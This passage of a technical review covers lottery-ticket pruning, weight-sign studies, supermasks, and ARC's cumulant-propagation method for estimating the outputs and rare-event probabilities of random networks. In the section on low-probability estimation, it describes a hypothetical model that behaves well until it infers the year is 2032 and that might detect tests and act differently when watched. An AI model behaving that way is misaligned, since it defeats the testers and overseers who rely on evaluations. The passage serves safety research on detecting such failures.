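Linear connectivity is also a poor guide to distance. At the point where each became stable, the full ResNet-20 was still closer to W0 than to its final weights, while ResNet-50 was already closer to its final weights. Two copies of ResNet-20 trained from the stable point ended up separated by more than half the distance the network travels during all of training, yet every network on the line between them was about equally accurate. Networks that end in the same region can therefore still differ considerably in their individual weights.

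Nearly all of this evidence comes from image networks that are small by current standards. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) say in *Sign-In to the Lottery* that iterative magnitude pruning takes a lot of computation and that its performance does not carry over well to larger models.

### Which signs matter

A ticket does not need its exact initial values. Frankle and Carbin added random noise to the starting weights of tickets from digit-classification networks. Noise with half the standard deviation of the initialization barely reduced accuracy. Even with noise at three times the initialization's standard deviation, the tickets did better than tickets whose starting weights were redrawn at random.

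Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* that the key property of each weight's initial value is its sign. They replaced the surviving weights in small image networks with new random values, shuffled values, or a single constant per layer. All three worked about as well as the original weights if every weight kept its initial sign, and worse if not.

This fits the noise experiment. If two sets of Gaussian weights have cosine similarity ρ, the share of weights whose signs differ is arccos(ρ)/π. By this formula, the weaker noise flips about 15% of signs and the stronger about 40%, less than the 50% expected from a fresh draw.

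More recent work found that in larger networks, the weight signs that matter often differ from the initial ones. Gadhikar and colleagues studied three methods that find a mask while training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and delete 90% of its weights. About half of the final signs differed from the initial ones, as expected by chance. They then retrained the sparse networks from various starting points, always using the learned mask.

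| Starting weights | AC/DC | RiGL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original training run) | 74.68% | 73.75% | 73.65% |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% | 73.74% | 73.77% |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Fresh random weights | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

Keeping the learned signs restored the full accuracy of each method, while keeping the learned magnitudes was hardly better than drawing new ones at random. Most of the sign changes happened in the first ten passes through the data. This may partly explain why rewinding works, since weights from early in training would already have many of the corrected signs. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) also describes evidence that iterative magnitude pruning can fail because resetting the weights discards sign information. But it cites an earlier finding that copying the signs to a newly initialized network was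 ineffective, so signs and a mask may not be enough in every setup.

A single neuron shows why a sparse network can have trouble correcting a sign by itself. Let its output be a · ReLU(w · z) for an input z, and suppose it has to learn ReLU(z) starting from a = 1 and w = −1. As in the earlier example of balance between layers, a² − w² keeps its initial value when the steps are very small, and that value is zero here. So w can reach zero only if a does too, and at that point both gradients vanish and learning stops. If the neuron has other inputs, their weights can keep a away from zero while w changes sign. Pruning can remove those weights afterward.

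Gadhikar and colleagues proved that no smooth reparametrization of the two weights can remove this obstacle. Their method for encouraging sign changes in sparse networks raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with a random mask from 71.6% to 72.2%, still below the results of methods that train all the weights for part of the time. *AC/DC on a Budget* (2026) supports the importance of these dense phases: most surviving weights had settled their signs by the end of the warm-up, and later corrections happened mainly while the deleted weights were active again. The paper counts weights that never changed sign among those that settled early, so it does not show how many initial signs survived.

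*Sign Lock-In* (Sakai and Ichikawa, 2026) seems to contradict the ResNet-50 result. It argues that most weights keep their initial signs, and that this is why the signs in trained networks look random. In a small transformer trained for 5,000 steps on artificial text, the share of flipped signs stayed well below half. Among models with up to 12.9 billion parameters, flips were rarer in larger models.

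Those larger models trained for only 1,000 steps, on one short passage of text per step. The learning rate and weight decay give a decay exponent of 0.003, so 99.7% of W0 remained in the weights. The result is therefore weak evidence about long pretraining. In the earlier AdamW example, 44% of W0 remained after 50,000 steps. If the updates are unrelated to W0, the formula above implies that about 35% of signs would have flipped by then, and practically 50% after 500,000 steps.

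Sakai and Ichikawa also proved a theorem about how often a weight changes sign, assuming it must pass close to zero to do so. If a weight gets close to zero with probability h, and returns there after each escape with probability at most g, then the probability of k or more substantial flips is at most h · g^(k−1), apart from a small allowance for unusually large steps. This limits repeated flips when g is well below 1, but it does not show that the first flip is rare, because h could be close to 1 over a long run.

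They also found that the sign patterns in three fully trained models, TinyLlama-1.1B and two image networks, had nearly the same singular values as random patterns. This does not show that the weights kept their initial signs, because the comparison did not include the models' initial weights, and signs that had all changed during training could look equally random.

### Masks on networks that never train

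A mask can also produce a working network without training the weights. Zhou and colleagues called such masks supermasks. They trained a copy of the network, then made a mask that kept the initial weights that had become large without changing sign. With this mask, the untrained network recognized digits with 80% accuracy, compared with about 10%, or chance, with a random mask. Replacing each initial weight with a constant of the same sign raised accuracy to 86%.

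These results led Zhou and colleagues to describe masking as a form of training. Magnitude pruning mostly deletes weights that were moving towards zero during training, so setting them to zero completes that movement. In their ticket experiments, fixing the deleted weights at zero generally worked better than fixing them at their initial values. When they fixed at zero only the deleted weights that had not moved away from it, and kept the rest at their initial values, the tickets did at least as well as with all deleted weights at zero.

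They also trained masks directly, by learning a probability of keeping each weight. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, gave each weight a score and kept a fixed percentage of the weights in every layer, choosing those with the highest scores. A weight's score rises when the signal it passes on would reduce the loss. The weights themselves never change, and deleted weights can return if their scores rise enough.

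The table gives results for random weights that all have the same size within a layer and differ only in sign. The first two rows are from Zhou and colleagues, who also scaled up the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

| Network | Random weights, learned mask | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Small MLP, digits | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.5% | 78.3% |
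| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 68.6% | 76.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50, ImageNet | 73.3% | 78.1% |

The subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50 had 20.6 million weights and was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million. Ordinary Gaussian weights worked less well on ImageNet, where Wide ResNet-50 reached 68.0% accuracy with them.

Ramanujan and colleagues use a counting argument to explain why such subnetworks exist. If each of S subnetworks has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. S grows so fast with width that this chance approaches zero. The number of possible masks is largest when they keep half the weights, and the best results came from keeping 30% to 70%.

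*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) proves that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that, without any training, approximates a given smaller network. As one step of the proof, it shows that deleting neurons from a large enough two-layer network can produce an approximation of any two-layer network with the same first-layer weights and bounded second-layer weights.

A simplified case shows that the mask still has to specify the solution, even though the random network supplies the values. Suppose the smaller network needs a weight of 0.37, to within 0.01, and the random network has 500 values drawn evenly between −1 and 1. Each value has a 1% chance of being close enough, so the chance that none is close enough is only 0.7%. But specifying which of the 500 to keep takes about 9 bits, while writing down the weight to the same precision takes fewer than 7.

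Learning can also happen entirely outside the hidden layers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) kept a transformer's internal weights at their random initial values and trained only the embeddings and the unembedding, which turns the last layer's activity into predictions. These models consistently reached 100% accuracy on four algorithmic tasks, including modular addition, and sometimes beat fully trained recurrent networks. Both the embeddings and the unembedding generally had to be trained.

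For modular addition, the learned embeddings formed circles, as they do in fully trained transformers. The internal matrices were still exactly W0, but training had adapted their inputs to them, which can make a random-network analysis wrong. The four tasks are simpler than what current language models do, so the experiment does not show that training the embeddings would be enough for such a model.

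### What a mask changes and how much it can contain

The distance between a ticket's starting weights and W0 follows from the number of deleted weights. Keeping a random tenth of a Gaussian matrix removes 90% of its squared Frobenius norm, so the Frobenius norm of the change is √0.9, or about 95%, of the original. For the 4,096-wide matrix with norm 64, the masked matrix has a norm of about 20 and lies about 61 away from W0. The spectral norm of the change is also about 95% of the original, and the cosine with W0 is 0.32.

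Keeping the largest tenth of the weights preserves more, but the matrix still changes by about 75% of its norm and has a cosine of 0.66 with W0, even though the surviving weights are restored to their exact initial values. By comparison, the rank-one change that matched W0 in spectral norm moved the same matrix by only 3% in Frobenius norm.

The mask can also contain a lot of information. If a share p of the weights survives, specifying which ones takes about

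H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits per original weight. For p = 0.1 this is 0.469, so a mask over a million weights takes about 469,000 bits, or 4.7 bits for each surviving weight. For the subnetwork of Wide ResNet-50, which kept 30% of 69 million weights, the total is about 61 million bits.

These figures are upper limits on how much the mask has learned from the data. Many masks may work equally well, and a mask found by magnitude pruning depends partly on W0, because weights that start large are often more likely to be kept. But in a supermask network, training changes only the mask, so all of the improvement over random guessing must come from the choice of which weights to keep. *No Free Prune* (2024) reaches a related conclusion from information theory, that there may be barriers to finding extremely sparse trainable subnetworks without first training the full network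 on data.

Another problem with inferring closeness from tickets is that iterative magnitude pruning takes the initial values from a saved copy, so it could find a ticket even if weight decay had removed every trace of W0 from the trained weights. A ticket is evidence about where training can start, but it doesn't directly show how close the trained weights are to W0.

The experiments do support the narrower claim that initial values and signs can matter in combination with a particular mask. In small networks, a ticket with its original values clearly outperforms the same mask with newly sampled values. The choice of mask matters at least as much, since random masks of the same sparsity also do worse. In larger networks, the useful values and signs come partly from early training.

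Some of the dependence on W0 may come only from which neuron takes on which role. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) used masks found from one initialization to train networks from another. Reordering the masks to match the new network's neurons significantly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A mask that fails with a new initialization may therefore still contain useful structure, but assigned to the wrong neurons.

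## Estimating what a random network does from its weights alone

The lottery-ticket experiments showed that two random networks with the same statistics can differ in important ways. Most theory of random networks averages over these differences. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, instead works from the weights of one particular network. In wide, fairly shallow networks, it estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling, but its accuracy depends on several properties that training removes.

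### Averages over networks and averages over inputs

Many results about random networks fix an input and average over the random weights. Examples include the derivation of the variance 2/n and the Gaussian-process limit, in which the outputs for any fixed set of inputs become jointly Gaussian over the choice of weights as the layers get infinitely wide. ARC instead fixes the weights and averages over random inputs. Following statistical physics, Wu and colleagues call an average over the random weights "annealed" and an average for one fixed set of weights "quenched".

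The average over random networks can be quite different from the value for a single network. For wide ReLU networks with one hidden layer, weights of variance 2/n and standard Gaussian inputs, the mean of each output over inputs is zero when averaged over all such networks, because the output weights are as likely to be negative as positive. In a single network, though, that mean is typically about 0.8 away from zero. Ensemble theory predicts this spread, but not the value for a particular network.

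Safety questions are usually about the specific network in use, which could be dangerous even if the average rate of unacceptable behavior across many possible networks were low. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the aim as inferring from a model's learned algorithm how often it would do something rare and unacceptable, without first observing it do so.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

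*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) formally states the problem of estimating a model's probability of catastrophe, given a distribution of inputs and a definition of catastrophe, when that probability is too small to measure by sampling. If a failure happens once in ten billion inputs, a billion test runs will probably miss it. Such a small probability matters mainly because the inputs may change after deployment and make the failure much more common.

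Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could feed it fake newspapers from 2032, but a capable model might detect inconsistencies and infer that it was being tested. They could instead randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, so that some combination would be convincing. An estimator that examined the model's internals might then find that three particular neurons would trigger the bad behaviour if active together, even if no tested input activated all three.

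Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calculates how many runs it would take to detect a failure that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The failure has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring each condition separately takes about three million in total. Separate measurements are enough only if the conditions are known to be independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

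Hilton described early experiments on small transformer language models with one to four layers, where the "catastrophe" was a particular word becoming the model's top prediction. These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use as much computation as about 100,000 runs of the model. The best method that drew on the model's internals used little more than the last layer's activity. It beat ordinary sampling but lost to importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for having done so. ARC then turned to a simpler case, random MLPs.

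### Following a distribution through the layers

Wu and colleagues studied random ReLU MLPs with L hidden layers of width n and the usual weight variance of 2/n. The inputs are vectors of n independent standard Gaussian numbers, and the problem is to estimate each output's average over these inputs, given the weights.

Sampling runs N random inputs through the network and averages the results. The mean squared error is the variance of the output divided by N, so reaching an error of ε² takes about 1/ε² runs. Each run requires about n² operations per layer, for a total of order n²/ε².

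Cumulant propagation runs no inputs at all. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for each layer in turn, in the form of cumulants. For a set of variables, the first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances:

κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y].

The third-order cumulants measure skew, and higher orders describe finer features of the distribution's shape. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third order up, so keeping only the low orders treats a layer as nearly Gaussian. A layer of width n has n^k cumulants of order k, or 16.8 million of order three at width 256. The algorithm therefore stops at a chosen maximum order K.

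Stopping early makes sense in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small terms. If the incoming values x_j are independent, the third cumulant of the sum Σ w_j x_j is

Σ w_j³ · κ₃(x_j).

Each w_j³ is about n^(−3/2) in size and has a random sign, so the n terms add up to only about 1/n. The sum is close to Gaussian even if the individual values are not.

Each layer takes two steps. Multiplying by the weight matrix W turns the mean vector μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ, and third-order cumulants get one factor of W for each of their three indices. This step introduces no new error.

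The ReLU step requires an approximation. Wu and colleagues write the ReLU function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are 1, z, z² − 1 and so on. These are uncorrelated with each other when z is a standard Gaussian. For a neuron whose sum has mean 0 and variance 1, the expansion begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5 · z + 0.199 · (z² − 1).

The constant term is the neuron's average output. Other means and variances give different coefficients, so the algorithm calculates them separately for each neuron. A general formula then combines the coefficients with the cumulants before the ReLU to give the cumulants after it. For two neurons i and j whose sums Z_i and Z_j are jointly Gaussian, it gives

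Cov(ReLU(Z_i), ReLU(Z_j)) = Σ (1/k!) · a_k(i) · a_k(j) · Cov(Z_i, Z_j)^k,

where the sum runs over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a_k(i) is k! times the coefficient of neuron i's k-th polynomial. The algorithm keeps only the first few terms. After the last layer, the estimated means are the answer.

### A network small enough to check by hand

With one hidden layer, the method is exact. Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

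y = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) − 2 · ReLU(2x₂).

Since x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the first neuron's sum is Gaussian with variance 3² + 4² = 25, and the second's has variance 4. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average of the ReLU is the integral of z times the density over positive z, which is

σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.399σ.

The two hidden neurons therefore average 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995 and 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.798, so the mean output is 1.995 − 2 · 0.798 = 0.399. The correlation of 0.8 between the two sums does not affect this mean. Sampling would need about 38,000 runs to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01.

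A second hidden layer makes the method approximate. Suppose y, which has mean 0.399 and variance about 3.80, passes through another ReLU. The true average output is 0.798, but the method estimates 0.993, which is 24% too high, because it treats y as Gaussian, which it is not. A wide layer would add up hundreds of such terms instead of two, bringing the sum much closer to a Gaussian.

### The error when a neuron is paired with itself

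Making the layers wider reduces some errors in the basic method, but not all of them. In a wide random layer of n neurons, the sums of two different neurons typically have a covariance of about 1/√n, or 1/16 at width 256. The later terms of the covariance formula contain higher powers of this covariance, so they are smaller. For neurons with variance 1, the second term is only about 2% of the first at width 256, and this ratio shrinks as the layer gets wider.

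If i and j are the same neuron, the covariance is its variance, which is 1 at any width. Using only the first term of the formula gives a variance of 0.25 after the ReLU, which is 27% below the exact value of 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. Every neuron in the next layer adds up n such variances, and the errors do not cancel because every estimate is too low. The same problem affects higher-order cumulants in which a neuron's index appears more than once.

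Wu and colleagues solved this with cumulants they call power cumulants, in which each neuron appears only once but may be raised to a power. At K = 2, for example, the algorithm calculates the averages of ReLU(Z) and ReLU(Z)² exactly and gets the variance from them. It still uses the short expansion for pairs of different neurons. For odd K, it also tracks one number that summarizes the largest cumulants of the next order. At K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance.

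In networks with four hidden layers, the full algorithm's error fell roughly as 1/n^K. Without these corrections, the error stopped falling as the network got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling.

### What the theorems guarantee

Wu and colleagues proved two results for random networks of width n with a fixed number of layers. Cumulant propagation reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling. A version that stores the cumulants more compactly takes time of order n/ε², which is faster than sampling by a factor of n.

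The faster result requires a target error ε² no larger than order 1/n². Both results also require ε to shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n, because otherwise K would have to grow without limit. The error is an average over random networks, so the error for a particular network could be larger. The activation function must be a polynomial, which excludes ReLU, although Wu and colleagues believe more work would remove this restriction.

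The results also leave out the effect of depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error, relative to the output's variance, is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K. In their experiments at width 256, the error grew roughly as L^K in the deeper networks. The error of sampling, measured the same way, doesn't depend on depth. It is an open problem whether any method of this kind can match sampling when depth grows in proportion to width.

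A general guarantee of beating sampling is probably impossible outside random MLPs. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample showing that even a small, logarithmic speedup is not always possible. The counterexample does not affect ARC's weaker conjecture, the matching sampling principle, which holds that an estimate deduced from a computation's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

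### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with 2 to 12 hidden layers and maximum orders K from 1 to 4. They treated the average over about 17 billion samples as the true answer and compared compute by counting arithmetic operations. At width 256 and four hidden layers, K = 1 takes about as much compute as running two inputs through the network, and K = 2 about as much as running 700.

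The compact versions of the algorithm outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. According to the theory, greater width should reverse this, but at width 256 tracking more cumulants was not worth the extra computation. In narrow, deep networks, raising K could increase the error. Results were similar with two smoother activation functions, GELU and tanh.

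The algorithm uses fewer operations than sampling, but it doesn't always take less time. On current hardware, it was faster for networks with two hidden layers but often slower for deeper ones. Wu and colleagues attribute much of this to inefficient code, which seems plausible, since a small fraction of the operations took most of the time.

The rare-event results are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU in a network with a function that outputs 1 if a neuron's sum exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the mean output is the probability of exceeding 3. With K = 3 and about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm had a relative error under 30% for probabilities around two in a million. That many samples would usually include no such events. The algorithm outperformed every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about two in 100 million, below which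 no method did much better than guessing zero.

Third-order cumulants account for much of this success. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Adding a third cumulant of 0.1 raises that estimate by 44%, to 0.00194, but doesn't change the estimated average of the ReLU. An error in the distribution's shape that hardly affects the mean can therefore greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. These probabilities are also harder to estimate for trained networks, where departures from a Gaussian are likely to be larger.

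Because the estimates are differentiable, they can also replace sampled losses in training. Wu and colleagues trained a student network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random teacher of width 16, using gradient descent on a K = 2 estimate of the difference between their outputs. This worked, but slightly less well than ordinary training with similar compute. They suggest that the estimate may get worse as the student's weights stop being random. Another possible reason is that sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel, whereas the errors of a deduced estimate can keep pushing the weights in the same direction. This is the paper's only experiment in which weights leave their initialization, and the teacher's weights stayed random.

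### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC and AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning contests, opened the problem to outsiders in 2026. Contestants submit a program that reads the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activity of its neurons within a fixed number of operations. AIcrowd ranks entries mainly by their error in the last layer and allows any method, including sampling.

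The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers, and its best entries appeared to be variants of ARC's third-order method, combined with small trained networks that refined the estimates. Phase 1 raised the depth to 32 without changing the width (AIcrowd, *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026). But the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling, so the organizers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give methods like cumulant propagation a better chance (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, 2026).

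The table below compares the rounds. The last column uses the leading terms of the operation counts in Wu and colleagues' paper, for whichever published version of the K = 3 algorithm needs fewer operations.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Depth divided by width | Operations allowed | Cost of K = 3, relative to the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.6 |
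| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 4.1 |

In every round, the budget allows about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The conjectured error of the K = 3 method is proportional to (L/n)³, which is 64 times larger in Phase 1 than in the warm-up, and the published algorithm would not have fitted the Phase 1 budget anyway. Sampling's success in Phase 1 is therefore what one would expect from the paper's own analysis. But ARC had expected the added depth to favour methods that analysed the network more deeply, and the result is evidence against that, since no such method reached the top in two months of competition with $50,000 in prizes.

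The ratio of depth to width is more favourable in Phase 2 than in either earlier round, but contestants would have to cut the third-order method's compute to about a quarter before they could use it. Submissions closed on 17 October 2026. A high score would not necessarily advance the programme of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC reserves a separate prize for the method that most improves understanding and says it is less interested in heavy sampling or finely tuned constants.

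### Which assumptions training breaks

The guarantees for cumulant propagation depend on several assumptions about the network and its inputs. Training breaks some of these assumptions, and others can fail even at initialization.

| Assumption | Why the method needs it | Does training break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's weights are independent Gaussian draws | Keeps higher cumulants small and different neurons nearly uncorrelated | Yes |
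| Different layers' weights are unrelated | Stops neglected terms from building up through the layers | Yes |
| The weights are unrelated to the inputs | Makes the inputs typical of what a random layer receives | Yes |
| Width is much greater than depth | Keeps the accumulated error small | No, but deep or narrow networks violate it |
| The inputs are Gaussian | Gives the exact cumulants to start from | No, but real data violate it |
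| No two layers or positions share weights | Gives every multiplication a fresh random matrix | No, but transformers and convolutional networks violate it |

The ratio of depth to width may be the smallest difficulty for language models. A model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 has a ratio of 1/128, which is better than in any round of the Challenge. But each layer contains several matrices and an attention step, so the conjectured error formula doesn't apply directly.

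The method can start from non-Gaussian input distributions if their cumulants are known. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which Fischer and colleagues trained small models on handwritten digits by tracking the means and covariances of each class. Wu and colleagues describe extending the method to data such as text, where the distribution is available only through examples, as a key challenge.

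The independence assumptions matter most for trained networks, because training removes the reason to believe that the discarded terms are small. Cumulant propagation uses the actual weights, so it would still run on a trained network and account for many of the changes. For example, if training added a rank-one change to the first layer, the estimated means and variances of that layer's sums would still be exact for Gaussian inputs.

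A single large weight can do this. In a random layer of width 4,096, a neuron's third cumulant is roughly 1/4,096, because each input's third cumulant is multiplied by the cube of its weight. If training sets one of those weights to 1, that input's third cumulant and all its higher cumulants are added to the neuron's at full size. Making the layer wider would not shrink them. The heavy-tailed weights in trained language models make this a realistic concern.

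Training can also undo the benefit of power cumulants. They correct the error for a neuron paired with itself, but rely on different neurons being nearly uncorrelated. Suppose two neurons learn almost the same feature, so that their sums have a correlation of 0.9. For variances of 1, the first term of the expansion gives a covariance of 0.225 after the ReLU, while the exact value for Gaussian sums is 0.296. The estimate is 24% too low, nearly as bad as for a neuron paired with itself. Exact formulas for pairs exist, but Wu and colleagues left them out because they make almost no difference in random networks. These formulas would not correct similar errors in groups of three or more neurons, and there are far too many such groups to check. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice" about which discarded terms training has made important.

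## Extending a random-network analysis through training

A single large trained weight can spoil the Gaussian approximation behind cumulant propagation while leaving the matrix very close to its initialization, W0.

Skewness, the third cumulant divided by the cube of the standard deviation, measures how lopsided a distribution is. It is zero for a Gaussian. When a ReLU neuron receives a standard Gaussian input, its output has variance 0.341 and third cumulant 0.326, so the skewness is

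0.326 / 0.341^1.5 ≈ 1.64.

In an equal-weight sum of n independent outputs of this kind, the third cumulant grows in proportion to n and the cube of the standard deviation in proportion to n^1.5. Their ratio, the skewness, therefore falls as 1/√n, to about 0.03 at n = 4,096. With random weights, it is typically about 0.002 because terms with opposite signs cancel.

Suppose training adds 1 to one weight of the 4,096-wide matrix whose entries started with standard deviation 1/64. The matrix moves by 1.6% of its Frobenius norm. But in the affected neuron, that one input contributes as much variance as all the others together, and the skewness of the sum rises to 1.64/2^1.5, or about 0.58. With an initial variance of 2/n, the skewness would be about 0.32.

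This matters most for rare events. The probability that the sum exceeds its mean by more than three standard deviations is about 0.0065, but a Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives 0.00135. Including the third cumulant raises the estimate to 0.0048. At five standard deviations, the Gaussian estimate is about 160 times too low, and the estimate with the third cumulant is about 12 times too low.

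Adding 1/64 to every weight of the same neuron changes the matrix by exactly as much in both the Frobenius and the spectral norm. It shifts the neuron's mean by about 25, or 31 standard deviations, so it affects the network's function far more. Yet the skewness stays near 0.04, and an estimator that uses the actual weights would estimate the new mean correctly. So neither the distance from W0 nor the effect on the function reliably indicates whether the approximation still works.

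### Theories that follow training from W0

Theorists have two main methods for following a wide network through training, including in the feature-learning regime. One is tensor programs, which Greg Yang, the first author of the paper on the spectral condition, developed. A tensor program breaks training down into simple operations on vectors with n entries, such as multiplying by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to each entry, and averaging over entries. After one gradient step with incoming vector h and gradient g, the layer's response to a new vector h′ is

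(W0 − η · g · hᵀ) · h′ = W0 · h′ − η · (h · h′) · g.

The program can therefore calculate with the original random matrix and a growing list of vectors, without writing out the updated matrix. As n goes to infinity, the entries of each vector behave like independent draws from one distribution, which the theory's rules derive from the earlier operations.

The analysis becomes difficult because the vectors soon depend on W0. The backward pass multiplies by W0ᵀ, so the next forward pass applies W0 to vectors that already depend on it. Suppose the weights have variance 1/n and v is a vector unrelated to W0, with entries of typical size 1. Then W0 · W0ᵀ · v is v plus noise whose entries also have typical size 1, so its cosine with v is about 0.71. An analysis that drew a fresh random matrix for each multiplication would miss the v term and leave only noise of that size. Tensor programs correct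 for the reuse of W0 at every step.

The other method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered materials. Blake Bordelon and Cengiz Pehlevan applied it to feature learning in deep networks in 2022. It replaces each layer with one typical neuron, driven by random signals whose statistics depend on the average behaviour of all the neurons. Solving the theory means finding statistics that match the behaviour they produce, usually by repeated approximation. The statistics include the similarity of a layer's activity for every pair of training examples and every pair of times, the same for the gradients, and measures of how a disturbance at one time affects the layer later. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, a single table of similarities has a trillion entries.

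| | Tensor programs | Dynamical mean-field theory | ARC's proposed induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it tracks | Distribution of the entries of each vector | Similarities across examples and times, and responses to disturbances | Distribution of activity over inputs, plus advice |
| Limit | Width goes to infinity, with steps and examples fixed | Usually the same; some versions also let the data grow | None intended, though current guarantees need large width |
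| Training steps | Any fixed number | Any fixed training time | The whole run |
| What it describes | Almost every random draw | Almost every random draw | One given network |

Taking the width to infinity first is a serious restriction. The theories allow any number of training steps, but that number must stay fixed as the width grows. A model with 4,096 neurons per layer trained for 500,000 steps has taken about 122 steps for each neuron in a layer, so without checking, there is little reason to expect the infinite-width limit to describe it accurately.

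Both theories also describe what nearly all wide networks have in common. Under μP, for instance, networks trained on the same data in the same order learn the same function in the infinite-width limit, whatever their seeds. Finite-width corrections can estimate how much the networks differ, but no amount of computation can show how a particular network differs from the rest unless the method uses that network's weights.

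### The matching sampling principle

The matching sampling principle covers trained networks as well as random ones. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center conjectures that every architecture has an estimator that can match sampling for any number of samples N. For any weights θ, there should be an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which the estimator

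- takes at most a constant factor longer than N runs of the network,
- has a mean squared error no greater than the variance divided by N, and
- is mechanistic.

This has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into two parts, c and x. The estimator has to predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its error is averaged over c. If c has 1,000 bits, it has 2^1,000 possible values, too many for π to list an answer for each.

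"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. In ARC's example, a simple analysis predicts that a function on n-bit inputs averages zero. If the estimator checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time, its estimate should be 100/2ⁿ. For n = 20 that is about 0.0001, whereas sampling would give 1. Winer extends the rule to parts of the network, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 samples is no reason to assume they are correlated in general. The estimator may choose at random what to examine, but it may not extrapolate from that to the rest. This should reduce the risk that a network's good behavior on every test leads to a wrong estimate, but it also rules out the easiest way to find structure.

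The conjecture is of little practical use if nobody can find π, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. A training algorithm T turns a random seed into weights, and an explaining algorithm E turns the same seed into an explanation. E may take at most a constant factor longer than T. The error is averaged over seeds as well as questions, so the explanations have to work for the networks that T typically produces, not for every set of weights. If E took as long as T, it would double the compute needed for training, which ARC considers acceptable for avoiding a catastrophe.

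Christiano, ARC's founder and executive director, is confident that explanations of a network's behaviour exist. But in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it through training.

### Advice that changes with each gradient step

ARC calls an explanation used in this way "advice". In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a small logic circuit outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. The inputs in each pair are both 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the pairs as independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the probability that the circuit outputs 1. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both pairs. Advice that identified the shared input would be enough to correct the estimate.

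For the neuron with one large weight, the advice could be the position of that weight, which takes 24 bits in a 4,096-wide matrix. The estimator would then treat that input separately, treat the rest of the sum as Gaussian, and get the correct 0.0065. It could also find this weight by searching the matrix. But much of what training adds is spread over many weights and layers, and searching for every important combination would take far too much computation.

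In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center therefore proposes building up the advice during training. At initialization the advice is empty, and cumulant propagation works without it. Each gradient step would then update the advice to identify the higher-order deviations from a Gaussian that have become important. The algorithm for this update would be the inductive step.

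Tracking the weights through training can reveal things that are hard to find in the finished weights. For example, a rank-one change with singular value 0.9 leaves no outlier in the spectrum of the running example, but anyone who recorded the update would know its direction exactly. Winer gives a more general argument from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program, including a neural network, can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. A method that had only the finished weights would fail on such a network. Ordinary training does not deliberately scramble weights, so this argument concerns the worst case.

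An error in the advice would not change the network's weights, because the estimator has the exact weights at every step. The induction therefore tolerates errors better than a simulation of training, where each error carries over into the next state. But missing a structure early on might make it harder to recognize what later steps build on it. And if training uses the estimate as its loss, as ARC eventually intends, the estimate's errors would affect the weights.

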